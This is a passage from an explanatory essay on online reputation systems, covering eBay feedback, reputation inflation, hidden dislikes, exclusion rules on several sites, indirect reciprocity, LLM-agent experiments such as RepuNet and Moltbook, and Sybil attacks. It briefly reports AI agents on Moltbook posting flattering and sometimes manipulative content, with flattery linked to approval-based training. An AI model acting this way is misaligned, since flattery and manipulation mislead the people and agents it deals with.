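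Hiding counts may do more for AI agents than for people. Hashemi and colleagues in effect tested hiding counts when they compared a world without counts to worlds with counts and shuffled titles, and the difference was significant for every model. Most of the models also had no preference for the top of the list, so a ranked list without numbers might hardly affect them. But they would need to receive the whole list, because an agent that fetches only the ten highest-scoring posts will vote on those ten whether or not it sees the numbers.

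## Why dislikes go missing

Herding distorts the votes people cast. Scores also become less accurate when people have a reason to vote and don't, which is harder to study because a missing vote leaves no record. Much of the evidence comes from eBay, where buyers and sellers can rate each other after each sale, so researchers can count the sales that went unrated.

In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) studied 36,233 items that sellers listed on eBay on one day in February 1999 and then sold. Buyers left no rating of the seller in 48 percent of these sales. In the rest, they left 18,569 positive ratings, 62 neutral and 111 negative, so 99.1 percent of the ratings were positive. The few negative ratings were mostly for serious failures, including 38 cases in which the buyer had paid and received nothing.

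Either nearly everybody was happy or many unhappy buyers kept quiet. Resnick and Zeckhauser suspect that many kept quiet. They call the pattern a "High Courtesy Equilibrium", in which buyers thank good sellers out of politeness and say nothing if they can't say something nice. eBay encouraged this by asking buyers to complain to the seller first and to leave a negative rating only as a last resort. Dellarocas and Wood later used the pattern of missing ratings to estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21 percent of sales. That estimate depends on assumptions about why people stay silent, but it would have to be far off for the true figure to be 1 percent.

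### Two sellers with the same record

If one in ten of the 1999 sales disappointed the buyer, the rate Resnick and Zeckhauser use for illustration, then about 3,600 buyers were disappointed and only 3 percent of them left a negative rating. Suppose a careful seller disappoints 4 percent of buyers and a careless one disappoints 20 percent. Suppose also that half of the happy buyers leave a positive rating, and each unhappy buyer has a 3 percent chance of leaving a negative one.

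| | Careful seller | Careless seller |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50 | 60 |
| Unhappy buyers | 2 | 12 |
| Happy buyers | 48 | 48 |
| Positive ratings | 24 | 24 |
| Chance of no negative ratings | 94% | 69% |

Most of the time, both sellers will show 24 positive ratings and no negative ones. The beta estimate gives each of them 25/26, or 0.96, which is right for the careful seller and far too high for the careless one. The Wilson bound is 0.86 for both. A better formula can't help, because the difference between the sellers lies in the ratings that buyers didn't leave. Showing the number of sales would help a little, since 48 percent of the careful seller's sales received positive ratings and only 40 percent of the careless seller's did. But readers would have to know that missing ratings are a bad sign, and some sellers have customers who rate less often.

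Resnick and Zeckhauser consider a worse case, a dishonest seller who behaves well in about half of their sales, presumably those of cheap items, and cheats in the rest. On average, this seller would collect around 30 positive ratings before the first negative one.

A first complaint may make the next one more likely, a possibility Resnick and Zeckhauser call "stoning". Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) found in *Learning from Online Ratings* that when a well-rated eBay seller gets a negative rating, later buyers become more likely to leave ratings, especially if their own experience was bad. One negative rating on a long, clean record may therefore deserve more weight than its share of the ratings.

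### The threat of retaliation

Some people stay silent out of courtesy, and others because they fear retaliation. Until 2008, an eBay seller who received a negative rating could leave one in return. In the 1999 data, when both sides left a rating, sellers rated the buyer positively 99.8 percent of the time if the buyer had been positive, but only 39 percent of the time if the buyer had been neutral or negative. That looks like retaliation, although a problem such as a lost parcel could also have annoyed both sides.

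The order of the ratings helps to show whether sellers retaliate or bad sales simply annoy both sides. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. If both sides were simply annoyed, the order should make little difference. Where both ratings were bad, the seller had rated second in more than 85 percent of cases. Sellers who returned a negative rating did so after a median of 0.8 days, whereas those who gave one to a buyer who had praised them took about three days.

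Retaliation was rare, at less than 1.2 percent of the sales in which both sides left a rating. Bolton and colleagues argue that it distorted ratings mainly through the threat of it, because buyers could see a seller's past retaliation and kept quiet or waited for the seller to rate first.

Sellers could also discourage complaints by giving the buyer a positive rating first. In the 1999 data, buyers who had already received a positive rating left a neutral or negative one in 0.07 percent of sales, compared with 0.81 percent otherwise. The difference may arise because good sellers rate earlier, but some buyers probably felt they owed the seller a favour.

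Reciprocity also helped eBay by getting many satisfactory sales rated. Sellers rated 87 percent of the buyers who had already rated them and 51 percent of the others. Removing every chance to reciprocate might have made eBay's ratings more honest but left far fewer of them.

### Removing the threat

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on its reform and compared two remedies in a laboratory with 192 students in Cologne. In each round, one student offered an imaginary item to three bidders. The winner paid automatically, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100 percent. Higher quality cost the seller more. Leaving a rating cost a small fee. Buyers had no way to misbehave, so any negative rating from a seller had to be retaliation.

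Some groups used eBay's open system. Others used a blind system, in which neither buyer nor seller saw the other's rating before giving their own. A third set of groups kept the open system but let the buyer add a score from 1 to 5 that the seller saw only as part of an average.

| | Open | Blind | Open, plus a score from buyers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
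| Chance of high quality from a seller with a feedback score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Gain in total value from trade | (baseline) | 16% | 27% |

Both remedies made a good score much more informative, but only the 27 percent gain was statistically significant. The blind system also led to many fewer ratings, as Bolton and colleagues had feared.

eBay introduced the buyers-only scores in 2007. They soon showed how much the public ratings had been hiding. About 15 percent of buyers who gave a seller the lowest average score, 1 out of 5, still left a positive public rating, and so did 30 percent of those who gave a 2. They had reason to be careful. Sellers retaliated against 47 percent of buyers who gave the lowest score along with a negative public rating, but against only 0.4 percent of those who hid the low score behind a positive one.

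In May 2008 eBay barred sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) said that fear of retaliation had kept buyers from being honest, and that buyers who received negative ratings went on to trade less. eBay also stopped letting buyers and sellers withdraw ratings by mutual agreement, because sellers could pester buyers to take criticism back.

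Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Anonymous Markets*, studied the effect of this ban, which the laboratory experiment did not test, by following a large sample of sellers over time. To avoid ratings distorted by fear, they measured satisfaction with the buyers-only scores that eBay had added a year before the ban. Those scores rose after the ban, most of all for sellers who had done badly before, and poorly rated sellers were no more likely to leave the site. The researchers conclude that sellers tried harder once buyers could criticise them safely. This is reasonable, although they saw only buyers' ratings, not the service itself.

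The ban hurt honest sellers, who could no longer use ratings to warn one another about bad buyers. Buyers could also threaten sellers with a negative rating to get something extra. eBay told sellers to report such buyers and promised to remove ratings left by anyone it suspended.

### Ratings that only go up

Ratings can become inflated even on a site that prevents retaliation, so fear is not the only problem. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large site where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry, and where both sides rate each other blind. The average public rating of workers rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect five grew from 33 to 85 percent. Ratings also rose on four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals.

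Filippas and colleagues estimate that more than half of the rise in scores came from lower standards, though workers may also have improved. They compared the stars with the written reviews. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The site also ran a trial in which it asked employers an extra question and kept their answers private. At first, the question was whether they would hire the worker again. About 15 percent said probably or definitely not, while fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said they definitely would not, 28 percent publicly gave more than four stars. Over the months of the trial, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose.

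After ten months, the site began showing employers the private scores, averaged in batches so that workers generally couldn't tell who had given which score. The scores started rising immediately, though the tone of the written reviews barely changed. Fear of retaliation is therefore an unlikely explanation. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers disliked hurting a worker's prospects and became more generous as soon as a low score could do that.

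This kindness also reinforces itself. When the average is 3.7, four stars is mild praise, but when the average is 4.85, four stars can lose somebody work. An employer who wants to be mildly positive now has to give five, which raises the average and makes the next four-star rating more damaging. In 2007, a five put a job in the top third, but by 2016 it meant only that the job was not in the bottom 15 percent. The site's scores had become much less useful for telling good workers from adequate ones, and the few remaining low scores depended on the raters' nerve as well as the quality of the work.

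### Sites without a visible dislike

Some sites, such as Instagram, let people like a post but give them no matching button to dislike it. If a post gets 40 likes from 4,000 viewers, the like count doesn't show whether the other 3,960 were bored or half of them were angry.

Since November 2021, YouTube has hidden dislike counts from viewers, though they can still dislike a video and its creator can still see the count. YouTube said that groups of users had organised campaigns to drive up dislikes, that small channels were hit hardest, and that such attacks became less common in a trial that hid the number. Its case is serious because viewers learn little about a video from a dislike count that reflects an organised campaign, and such a count can drive a beginner away.

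Jawed Karim, one of YouTube's founders, objected that viewers need a quick way to spot bad videos. A repair guide with 2,000 likes and 6,000 dislikes now looks the same as one with 2,000 likes and 20 dislikes, so a viewer may follow the bad one and damage a boiler. Comments can warn people, but they take longer to read and the creator can delete them.

The eBay reforms don't do much to justify YouTube's decision to hide dislike counts. eBay hid each buyer's score from the seller but still showed the averages to everyone else, whereas YouTube showed the total to creators and hid it from the viewers who had to decide what to watch. Fear of retaliation was never much of a problem on YouTube, because creators couldn't see who had disliked a video. The private scores on the hiring site suggest that people are more candid when their ratings do no harm, but ratings that viewers can't see don't help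 them choose. YouTube could have discounted sudden bursts of dislikes from people who hadn't watched the video, which would have dealt with some of the campaigns and kept the count as a warning to viewers.

### Downvotes on Moltbook

Dislikes are even scarcer among Moltbook's AI agents, which can downvote but hardly ever do. *Form Without Function* reports that posts received 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes in the site's first 40 days, so downvotes made up about 0.6 percent of votes on posts. Agents cast 1,084 downvotes across 6.7 million comments. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 percent of all votes.

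The agents had plenty to dislike. Cairn's trial rated about a tenth of the most active commenters as consistently poor. *Form Without Function* used an automatic classifier to label posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The ten accounts with the most such items had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, or 368 upvotes for each downvote, compared with 163 for posts across the site. One account received 165 of the 218 downvotes. The classifier surely made mistakes, and its "manipulative" label covers a lot of overheated rhetoric, but the votes did little to distinguish these accounts.

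Agents may express disapproval in ways other than dislikes. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found that they enforce community norms by objecting in words and tend to disengage from conflicts instead of escalating them. *Form Without Function* detected disagreement in only 0.01 percent of replies, so the two studies evidently count different things as objections. Neither objecting in a comment nor disengaging lowers the author's karma.

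Nobody has established why agents downvote so rarely. Retaliation, the main suspected cause on eBay, seems an unlikely explanation, because 91 percent of authors whose posts drew comments never commented in their own threads, and agents that don't come back are less able to retaliate.

Moltbook's instructions are a more plausible explanation for the missing dislikes. They advised agents to upvote helpful posts and correct wrong ones, so an agent that followed them would respond to an error with a comment rather than a downvote. The March redesign of the agents' checklist added a step for upvoting, which had little clear effect on votes, but no step for downvoting. The effect of a downvoting step remains untested. Its absence can't fully explain the lack of dislikes, because agents had cast most of their three million upvotes before the checklist mentioned voting.

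The models' training may also discourage downvotes. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers, which can make them agreeable to the point of flattery. *Form Without Function* attributes the agents' flattering tone to the models rather than their instructions, because the tone persisted through all six instruction changes that the study tracked. The study did not test whether the same habit suppresses downvotes. A direct test would show the same bad posts to agents running on differently trained models, with instructions that describe both votes in equally neutral terms.

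## How disliked agents come to be ignored or excluded

Agents on Moltbook can post rubbish almost without penalty because hardly any of them downvote. On sites whose members do downvote, a bad score can also lead to *exclusion*, which means any loss of contact or reach that follows from a bad reputation. Exclusion varies in severity.

| Form of exclusion | What the agent loses | Who usually decides |
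|---|---|---|
| Hidden posts | Readers who don't click to open them | Software, from votes |
| Lower ranking | Readers who don't scroll far | Software, from votes or predictions |
| Posting limits | The chance to post often, or at all for a while | Software |
| Lost privileges | Powers such as voting or moderating | Software or moderators |
| Block or mute | One reader | That reader |
| Ban | The whole community | Moderators, staff or software |

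An agent can easily miss the first two. Its posts look normal on its own screen, and all it notices is that nobody replies.

### Hidden comments on Slashdot and Reddit

Slashdot, a technology news site, began scoring comments in the 1990s. According to Slashdot's *Karma, Thresholds, Abuse, etc*, each comment has a score from −1 to 5, and each reader chooses the lowest score they want to see. Members take short turns as moderators, raising or lowering these scores. Their ratings affect the commenter's karma, which has six levels from "Terrible" to "Excellent".

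Low karma also affects an agent's future comments. O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables*, part of a handbook on the program that runs Slashdot, explains that when a member's karma falls below a set level, their new comments start at a score of 0 instead of the usual 1 until their karma recovers. Readers who hide everything below 1 will therefore not see a disliked member's new comment, however good it is, unless a moderator raises its score first.

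Slashdot makes everyone wait 120 seconds between comments, and it temporarily bans anyone whom moderators mark down several times in a short span, a measure described in its FAQ as "a cooling off period". Karma helps decide who gets to moderate, so disliked members also lose their say over other people's scores. Slashdot advises members in the FAQ not to worry too much about karma because "it's just an integer in a database", which seems a little disingenuous.

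Reddit's main tool for hiding comments is Crowd Control, which the moderators of each community can set to one of three levels. Reddit's *CrowdControlLevel*, a page for developers, defines them:

- Lenient collapses comments from people with negative karma in that community.
- Medium also collapses comments from new Reddit users.
- Strict adds everyone who hasn't joined the community.

Reddit's Crowd Control collapses comments based on the commenter's karma in that particular forum. Someone with 50,000 points from cooking forums and −3 in a physics forum will have their physics comments collapsed, so a score earned on one subject isn't applied to another. But from the medium level up, Crowd Control treats newcomers the same way as people the community dislikes.

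Many communities automatically remove posts from accounts with too little karma or too short a history. In 2024, a Reddit employee who posts as enthusiastic-potato introduced an alternative, the Reputation Filter, which combines karma with other signals such as account verification and holds suspicious posts for a moderator to check. Moderators reversed its removals less often than those made by karma and age limits, according to the announcement. The announcement gave no figures, and Reddit was promoting its own tool, but a rule that uses several signals should make fewer mistakes than one that uses a single number.

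In August 2026 Reddit said it wanted to rely less on karma and account age. According to Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026), karma has been keeping out many genuine newcomers. Reddit has given more communities access to Rules Hub, an AI system that checks posts against a community's rules (Hutchinson, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, 2026). Moderators choose which rules it enforces and whether it queues, filters or removes posts that break them, according to Stuff (2026), which adds that karma isn't going away. If the AI applies the rules well, checking the post should be fairer to an unpopular author with a good post than checking only the author's score.

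Sites can also hide individual items regardless of who wrote them. On LessWrong, *Hide comments in downvoted threads is now active* announced a change that collapsed every comment that had fallen to −4, whatever the reader's settings. One member complained in the discussion that karma losses weren't tied to particular comments, so authors could learn that somebody disliked something without knowing what to change.

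Individual members can also exclude one another. In 2016 Reddit introduced a blocking tool that let members effectively mute people who posted offensive or harassing comments (Fortune, 2016). Blocking needs no one else's agreement, but an unreasonable block does little harm because the disliked agent loses only one reader.

### Stack Exchange's automatic bans

Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, automatically stops members from asking questions if too many of their earlier ones were poorly received. It has a similar ban for answers. Nobody else can see either ban, and banned members can still vote and comment.

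Stack Exchange keeps its exact rule for posting bans secret to make it harder to get around, but the rule depends partly on downvotes, according to a community FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, the site where members discuss the network. Members first get a warning, and the software may stop them from posting for a few days. If their posts continue to be poorly received, they are banned. Deleting the bad posts doesn't help, because their downvotes still count and the deletion itself can count against the author. Meta Stack Exchange uses a different vote threshold because members there often downvote to show disagreement.

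A suspension is a separate penalty that a person imposes for a limited time. It temporarily sets the member's reputation to 1, which removes privileges such as voting and commenting. Other members can see a suspension, whereas the automatic penalty is private and has no set end date.

The filter also uses internet addresses, so somebody who has never posted a bad question can be banned because another person at the same university or office triggered it. The FAQ recommends browsing from a different location.

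### X's predicted dislikes

X doesn't give accounts a public karma score. Its "For You" feed ranks each post separately for each viewer, using a model that predicts what that viewer would do on seeing it. X (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P$ is the predicted probability that the viewer takes an action, and $w$ is the weight X gives that action. Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocking or muting the author, reporting the post and tapping "not interested" have negative weights.

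The version of the code X published in May 2026 did not include the weights. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays a TechCrunch report, X added them in August, along with a page where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing any labels X has put on their account or posts. Outsiders can't confirm that the site runs exactly the published code.

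Social Media Today lists the negative weights as −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block. By comparison, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the August code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply.

Suppose X's model predicts a 10 percent chance that a viewer will like a post and a 1 percent chance that they will reply. Each prediction adds 0.05, for a score of 0.10. If the model also predicts a 0.1 percent chance that the viewer will mute the author and a 0.1 percent chance of a block, these subtract 0.059 and 0.031, leaving 0.01. A 0.01 percent chance of a report subtracts another 0.023, which makes the total negative. X then rescales the score into a narrow band just above zero, where the post ranks below every post with a non-negative total. Tiny differences in the predicted chance of a mute, block or report can therefore decide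 whether strangers ever see an author's posts.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what earlier viewers did. Many people were therefore wrong to divide the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The report weight is also large partly because reports are rare, so a small weight would have no noticeable effect. For the same reason, the weights don't show that X considers a mute worse than a block.

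The formula has no term for how many people have already blocked an account. Past blocks probably matter anyway, because the model learns from users' past actions and may predict that people similar to those who blocked an author will block the author too. The published code doesn't show how strong this effect is. If it is strong, an account's bad reputation exists only inside the model, where neither the account's owner nor viewers can look it up.

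Before scoring posts, X removes those by authors the viewer has blocked or muted. A second set of rules removes spam and abuse. X skips 26 of these checks when the viewer follows the author, so a post can reach only the author's followers.

There is a good case for counting dislikes this way. Twitter's earlier formula also weighted predicted negative feedback heavily, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed this because people can improve their own feeds by showing the site what they don't want. On a forum with a single public score, one person's dislike of an author can decide what everyone else sees, but with this method it need not.

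### When refusing help looks bad

Software can exclude disliked agents in many cases, but members also have to decide whether to answer, trade with or work with them. A member who refuses may look unhelpful to people who saw only the refusal. Biologists and economists have studied this problem in models of why strangers help each other.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998) models a population where strangers meet in pairs, probably only once, and one can help the other at a small loss to itself. Each player has a visible score that rises by one when they help and falls by one when they refuse. In simulations, cooperation could continue when players helped only those with high enough scores.

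In 2001, Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein examined a flaw in image scoring. A player who refuses to help a cheat loses a point, just as the cheat does for refusing to help an honest player. Leimar and Hammerstein compared image scoring with standing, a rule the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. Under standing, a player loses their good reputation only by refusing to help someone who has a good reputation, so refusing a cheat is justified and does not harm the player's reputation.

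Suppose there are three agents: a freeloader with a bad record, a regular member with a score of 0, and an onlooker who helps anyone whose reputation isn't bad. Giving help lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and receiving it raises the payoff by 3. The freeloader asks the regular member for help. Later, the regular member asks the onlooker for help.

| Rule | Regular refuses the freeloader | Regular helps the freeloader |
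|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Score falls to −1, onlooker refuses, regular ends with 0 | Score rises to 1, onlooker helps, regular ends with 2 |
| Standing | Good name kept, onlooker helps, regular ends with 3 | Good name kept, onlooker helps, regular ends with 2 |

Under image scoring, the regular does better by helping the freeloader, so the rule rewards behaviour that keeps freeloaders going. If the regular refuses, the onlooker turns the regular away and also falls to −1, which gives the next agent reason to refuse the onlooker. Leimar and Hammerstein argued that a self-interested player under image scoring should care only about their own score. In their simulations, standing did better than image scoring.

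Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa (2004) tested 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging others and a rule for acting on the judgment. Eight of them, now called the "leading eight", kept cooperation high and resisted takeover by other strategies. In all eight, an agent that refuses to help a good agent becomes bad, a good agent that refuses to help a bad one stays good, and a bad agent can become good again by helping a good one. The eight differ in how they judge other dealings with bad agents. In four of them, for example, a good agent becomes bad by helping a bad one.

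Apache Answer's point rules have the same flaw as image scoring. The two readers who downvoted the risky database advice each lost a point, and they would have lost it even if the advice had been excellent. This penalty discourages careless downvotes, but it also discourages justified ones. A rule based on standing would refund the point when the downvote was justified, but the site would need another way to judge the answer.

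The standing rule requires more memory than image scoring, because an observer has to know both what the regular did and what reputation the freeloader had at the time. When Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested the two rules on human volunteers in 2001, people behaved more like image scorers, perhaps for this reason. Software can keep the records easily, but the records have to agree. Christian Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that the leading eight strategies often fail when each agent keeps its own opinions and sometimes observes wrongly. An onlooker that never heard about the freeloader's past will mistake the regular's justified refusal for selfishness and refuse the regular in turn, and other agents will then disagree about whether the onlooker was right.

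### Cutting links in RepuNet

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents would shun bad partners if they could. Their system, RepuNet, let 20 agents form opinions of one another, gossip, and choose whom to keep dealing with. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model far behind current ones.

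After each meeting, an agent writes an opinion of its partner and gives a score from −1 to 1. One sample opinion calls an agent named James too self-centred. The agent also writes how it thinks others see it, then decides whether to keep a link to the partner for future dealings. If it is especially pleased or displeased, it may tell a third agent, which can revise its own opinion of the partner and cut its own link. The agents are prompted to do each step, and no formula sets the scores.

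The agents played three games. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In the second, they decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving scheme. In the third, one agent invested money with another, who could share the proceeds as promised or keep them. Ren and colleagues ran each game five times, and also tested it with some or all of RepuNet removed. The table gives the average share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds.

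| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Opinions but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no opinions | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperation was close to universal with RepuNet and nearly vanished without it. Agents with good reputations formed tight groups and left the cheats isolated, at least in the runs that Ren and colleagues show.

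The third row is less certain. The article's text says that cooperation fell below 20 percent without the reputation part, but its table gives 26 to 46 percent. The results also varied widely between runs, with a margin of 34 percentage points around the 26 percent figure. Either way, agents that could gossip but not record opinions cooperated much less than agents with the full system.

Removing gossip caused a drop of two to four points, which is within the margins of error. In the energy game, about 90 percent of the gossip was positive, and the agents discussed most had the better reputations. This resembles the voting on Moltbook. Such gossip does little to warn agents about cheats, which may be why removing it mattered so little. With only 20 agents, though, most would soon have met the cheats themselves, and gossip should matter more in a community too large for that.

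The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from exclusion. Agents with RepuNet could remember who had cheated, worry about their own reputations and cut links to bad partners, and no version of the test removed link-cutting while keeping the opinions. Cooperative agents had high reputations in all three games, but the agents were judging cooperation, so this was almost guaranteed. RepuNet's written opinions could in principle record that an agent refused James because James had cheated, which is what standing requires and a single number can't do. Ren and colleagues did not test whether the agents took such reasons into account.

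### What downvotes do to authors

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Justin Cheng, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jure Leskovec, 2014) examines whether dislikes teach people to write better comments, using the comment sections of four news sites. The researchers matched pairs of commenters who had similar histories and had written comments of similar quality, as estimated from the text, but where one comment was received well and the other badly. They then compared what the two commenters did next.

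The downvoted authors posted more often, and their later comments were worse, as judged both by the text-based estimate and by other members. They also became more likely to downvote other people. Upvotes did not make authors write better or more often. Authors who got no votes at all were the most likely to leave.

Matching can't rule out every other explanation, because the program that estimated quality may have missed something readers noticed, such as a sneering tone that was getting worse anyway. The sites were also general news and entertainment sites, where people argue a lot. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025), which proposes a tool to help Reddit moderators find and reward good posts, cites research in which upvotes did lead to better behaviour. The two results may reflect different communities. The downvote finding is more worrying for a site that relies on downvotes, because the author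 it most wants to discourage may respond by posting twice as much.

Some people enjoy being downvoted, because a falling total is a kind of high score for a troll. Reddit once limited the negative comment karma shown on a profile to −100, partly because of "downvote trolls" and partly to soften mass downvoting of someone who had lost an argument, Alfonso reported in *Reddit just made life a lot harder for its trolls*.

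If the findings about silence hold elsewhere, hiding an author's posts makes them leave sooner, while downvoting the posts makes them stay longer. Trolls are likely to give up when nobody reacts to them, which is a good argument for hiding their posts, but an honest newcomer whose posts the software hides is just as likely to leave. AI agents may differ from people, since an agent can't react to votes if its program never passes them to the model.

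### Excluding the wrong agent

Any rule that acts on dislikes will sometimes catch an honest agent, because some dislikes are mistaken. Suppose 10 percent of an honest agent's ratings are unfair dislikes, each independent of the others, and a site excludes any agent that gets three or more dislikes in a block of ten ratings. The chance of this happening in one block is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10(0.1)(0.9^9) - 45(0.1^2)(0.9^8) \approx 0.07$$

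If an honest agent faces a 7 percent risk of wrongful exclusion with each block of ten ratings, the chance of at least one wrongful exclusion over 100 ratings is $1 - 0.93^{10}$, or about 52 percent. If the site instead checks the latest ten ratings after every new one, the chance over the same 100 ratings is about 75 percent. An active and honest agent will therefore probably end up excluded, and sooner the more it contributes.

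A site can wrongly flag fewer good agents by waiting for more ratings before it acts. If the same 30 percent limit is applied to blocks of 20 ratings (six dislikes or more), the chance of wrongly flagging a good agent falls to about 1.1 percent per block and about 5.5 percent over 100 ratings. Longer blocks also catch slightly more bad agents. An agent that gets dislikes 40 percent of the time reaches the limit in 87 percent of blocks of 20, compared with 83 percent of blocks of ten. However, the site takes twice as long to act against a bad agent.

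These figures hold only if raters make their mistakes independently. Herding and organised downvoting make ratings depend on each other, so three dislikes in a row may reflect only one person's opinion.

One exclusion can also lead to others. According to enthusiastic-potato's post, Reddit asked moderators how they judge an unfamiliar member's profile and found that removed posts and earlier bans were the most important signals. This is sensible if the earlier decisions were right, but the next moderator also counts mistaken ones as evidence.

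### Getting back in

A wrongly excluded agent needs new ratings to correct its score, but exclusion keeps away the people who would give them. Suppose an agent has 2 likes and 6 dislikes, for a beta estimate of 0.30, and a site hides every agent below 0.40. The agent may have been unlucky, or its owner may since have switched it to a much better model. Even if all its later posts are excellent, nobody sees them, so the estimate stays at 0.30. The site's records will never contain evidence that the exclusion was a mistake, and the site's owners may well conclude that the rule is working.

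RepuNet partly addresses exclusion, because gossip can change an agent's reputation among those who no longer meet it. However, good gossip can only persuade a listener to keep an existing link, not to form a new one, so an agent whom everybody has dropped needs a chance meeting to regain a link.

Decay helps a hidden agent return if it depends on elapsed time, which Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor does not. If the agent's likes and dislikes lose half their weight every month, its estimate rises to 0.33 after one month, 0.38 after two and 0.42 after three, when its posts become visible again. But the estimate can only approach 0.5, so a site that hides everyone below 0.5 would never readmit the agent. Decay also readmits an agent that has reformed and one that is waiting to cheat again after the same delay.

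Appeals are better at correcting clear errors than at helping agents who are merely unpopular, since a reviewer who reads the downvoted posts may not like them either. A person reviewing a Stack Exchange ban can see when somebody else at the same address caused it. But Stack Exchange doesn't lift these bans on request, and its moderators can't lift them. Members who are sure a ban is an error can write to the staff, though appeals take staff time and the community FAQ warns that reactivating accounts isn't a high priority. Slashdot also invites anyone who thinks a ban is unfair to get in touch.

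An agent must also know what happened in order to appeal. X's downloadable file helps, but it covers labels and not the model's predictions. An author whose posts rank low because the model predicts that people will mute them would therefore have nothing to contest.

A site can give excluded agents a limited chance to collect new ratings. On Stack Exchange, for example, members with a question ban can improve their old posts, which stay visible and can still gain votes. Those who can't improve them may ask one new question six months after their last. The ban returns as soon as they post it, but a good reception may be enough to end it. One question is a very small sample, though, and if readers misjudge it, the member waits another six months. Answer bans have no such exception. They "never expire", according to Stack Exchange's *Why are answers no longer being accepted from my account?*,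 and end only when the member's good contributions outweigh the bad answers.

Slashdot's arrangement is less harsh on the excluded member. Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* advises moderators to read with a low threshold, so they see comments that most readers have hidden, and to spend more of their points on promoting comments than on demoting them. Moderators can therefore still find and promote a disliked member's good comment. This works only if they follow the advice, even though reading a site's worst comments is unpleasant.

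X's feed code can lift one post to about fifteenth place when the post has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. X designed this for newcomers, and an account with 50,000 followers whose reach has collapsed doesn't qualify.

A site could make a similar allowance for disliked agents with only a few readers. Suppose it shows a hidden agent's posts to ten willing raters. If the agent now pleases eight of them, its totals become 10 likes and 8 dislikes, and its estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.55. If it still pleases only two, its estimate falls to 0.25 and it stays hidden. Ten ratings are usually enough to separate these two cases, though a few people have to read some bad posts. On a large site it is hard to decide which agents to test, because most hidden accounts may be spam, and anyone who can easily create accounts could use up all the raters' time.

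## False accounts, bought votes and discarded names

Giving every hidden agent a fresh trial before ten raters works only if accounts are scarce. Otherwise a spammer could open enough accounts to supply the raters too. Computer scientists call it a *Sybil attack* when one party runs many accounts that pose as independent agents. John Douceur of Microsoft Research described the attack in 2002. The name comes from a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

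The simplest use of Sybil accounts is self-promotion, which distorts likes and karma. On the forum in the database example, each like is worth 10 points, so an agent with six puppet accounts could pass 52 points without writing anything useful, if the forum lets new accounts vote. An attacker can also use the accounts to slander a rival with dislikes, which are so scarce on most sites that a handful can do real damage. Apache Answer deducts one point from an account that casts a downvote, but this doesn't deter the attacker, who has no use for the puppet's score.

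People can also buy likes and followers without running extra accounts themselves. The seller may supply them from bots, hijacked accounts or real people paid to click. Follower counts are affected most, because other users can't cancel a fake follow with an opposing vote.

*Whitewashing* means dropping a name with a bad record and starting again under a new one. It needs only one account at a time and leaves every count accurate, but readers who see a clean record can't tell whether it belongs to a newcomer or a returning cheat. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat it as a separate threat from Sybil attacks, and the usual remedies differ. For example, making new accounts wait a week before voting slows down sock puppets but barely affects a whitewasher who only wants to post.

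### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* score can resist Sybil attacks. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so two accounts that swapped all the ratings they had given and received would also swap scores. Net scores, the beta estimate and PageRank are all symmetric. EigenTrust isn't, because it gives special treatment to the accounts on its founders' list.

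The 20-account follower network from the PageRank example illustrates the proof. Account A has six followers and scores 6.1 units. Account B scores 9.9 units with two followers, both of them well followed. Suppose the attacker is one of A's followers, with a score of 1 unit.

1. The attacker opens 20 new accounts.
2. The new accounts follow one another in exactly the pattern of the original 20. The copy of B has two followers, and each of those has five.
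3. The pattern contains nothing that separates the copy from the original, so a symmetric score must give B and its copy the same result, 9.9.

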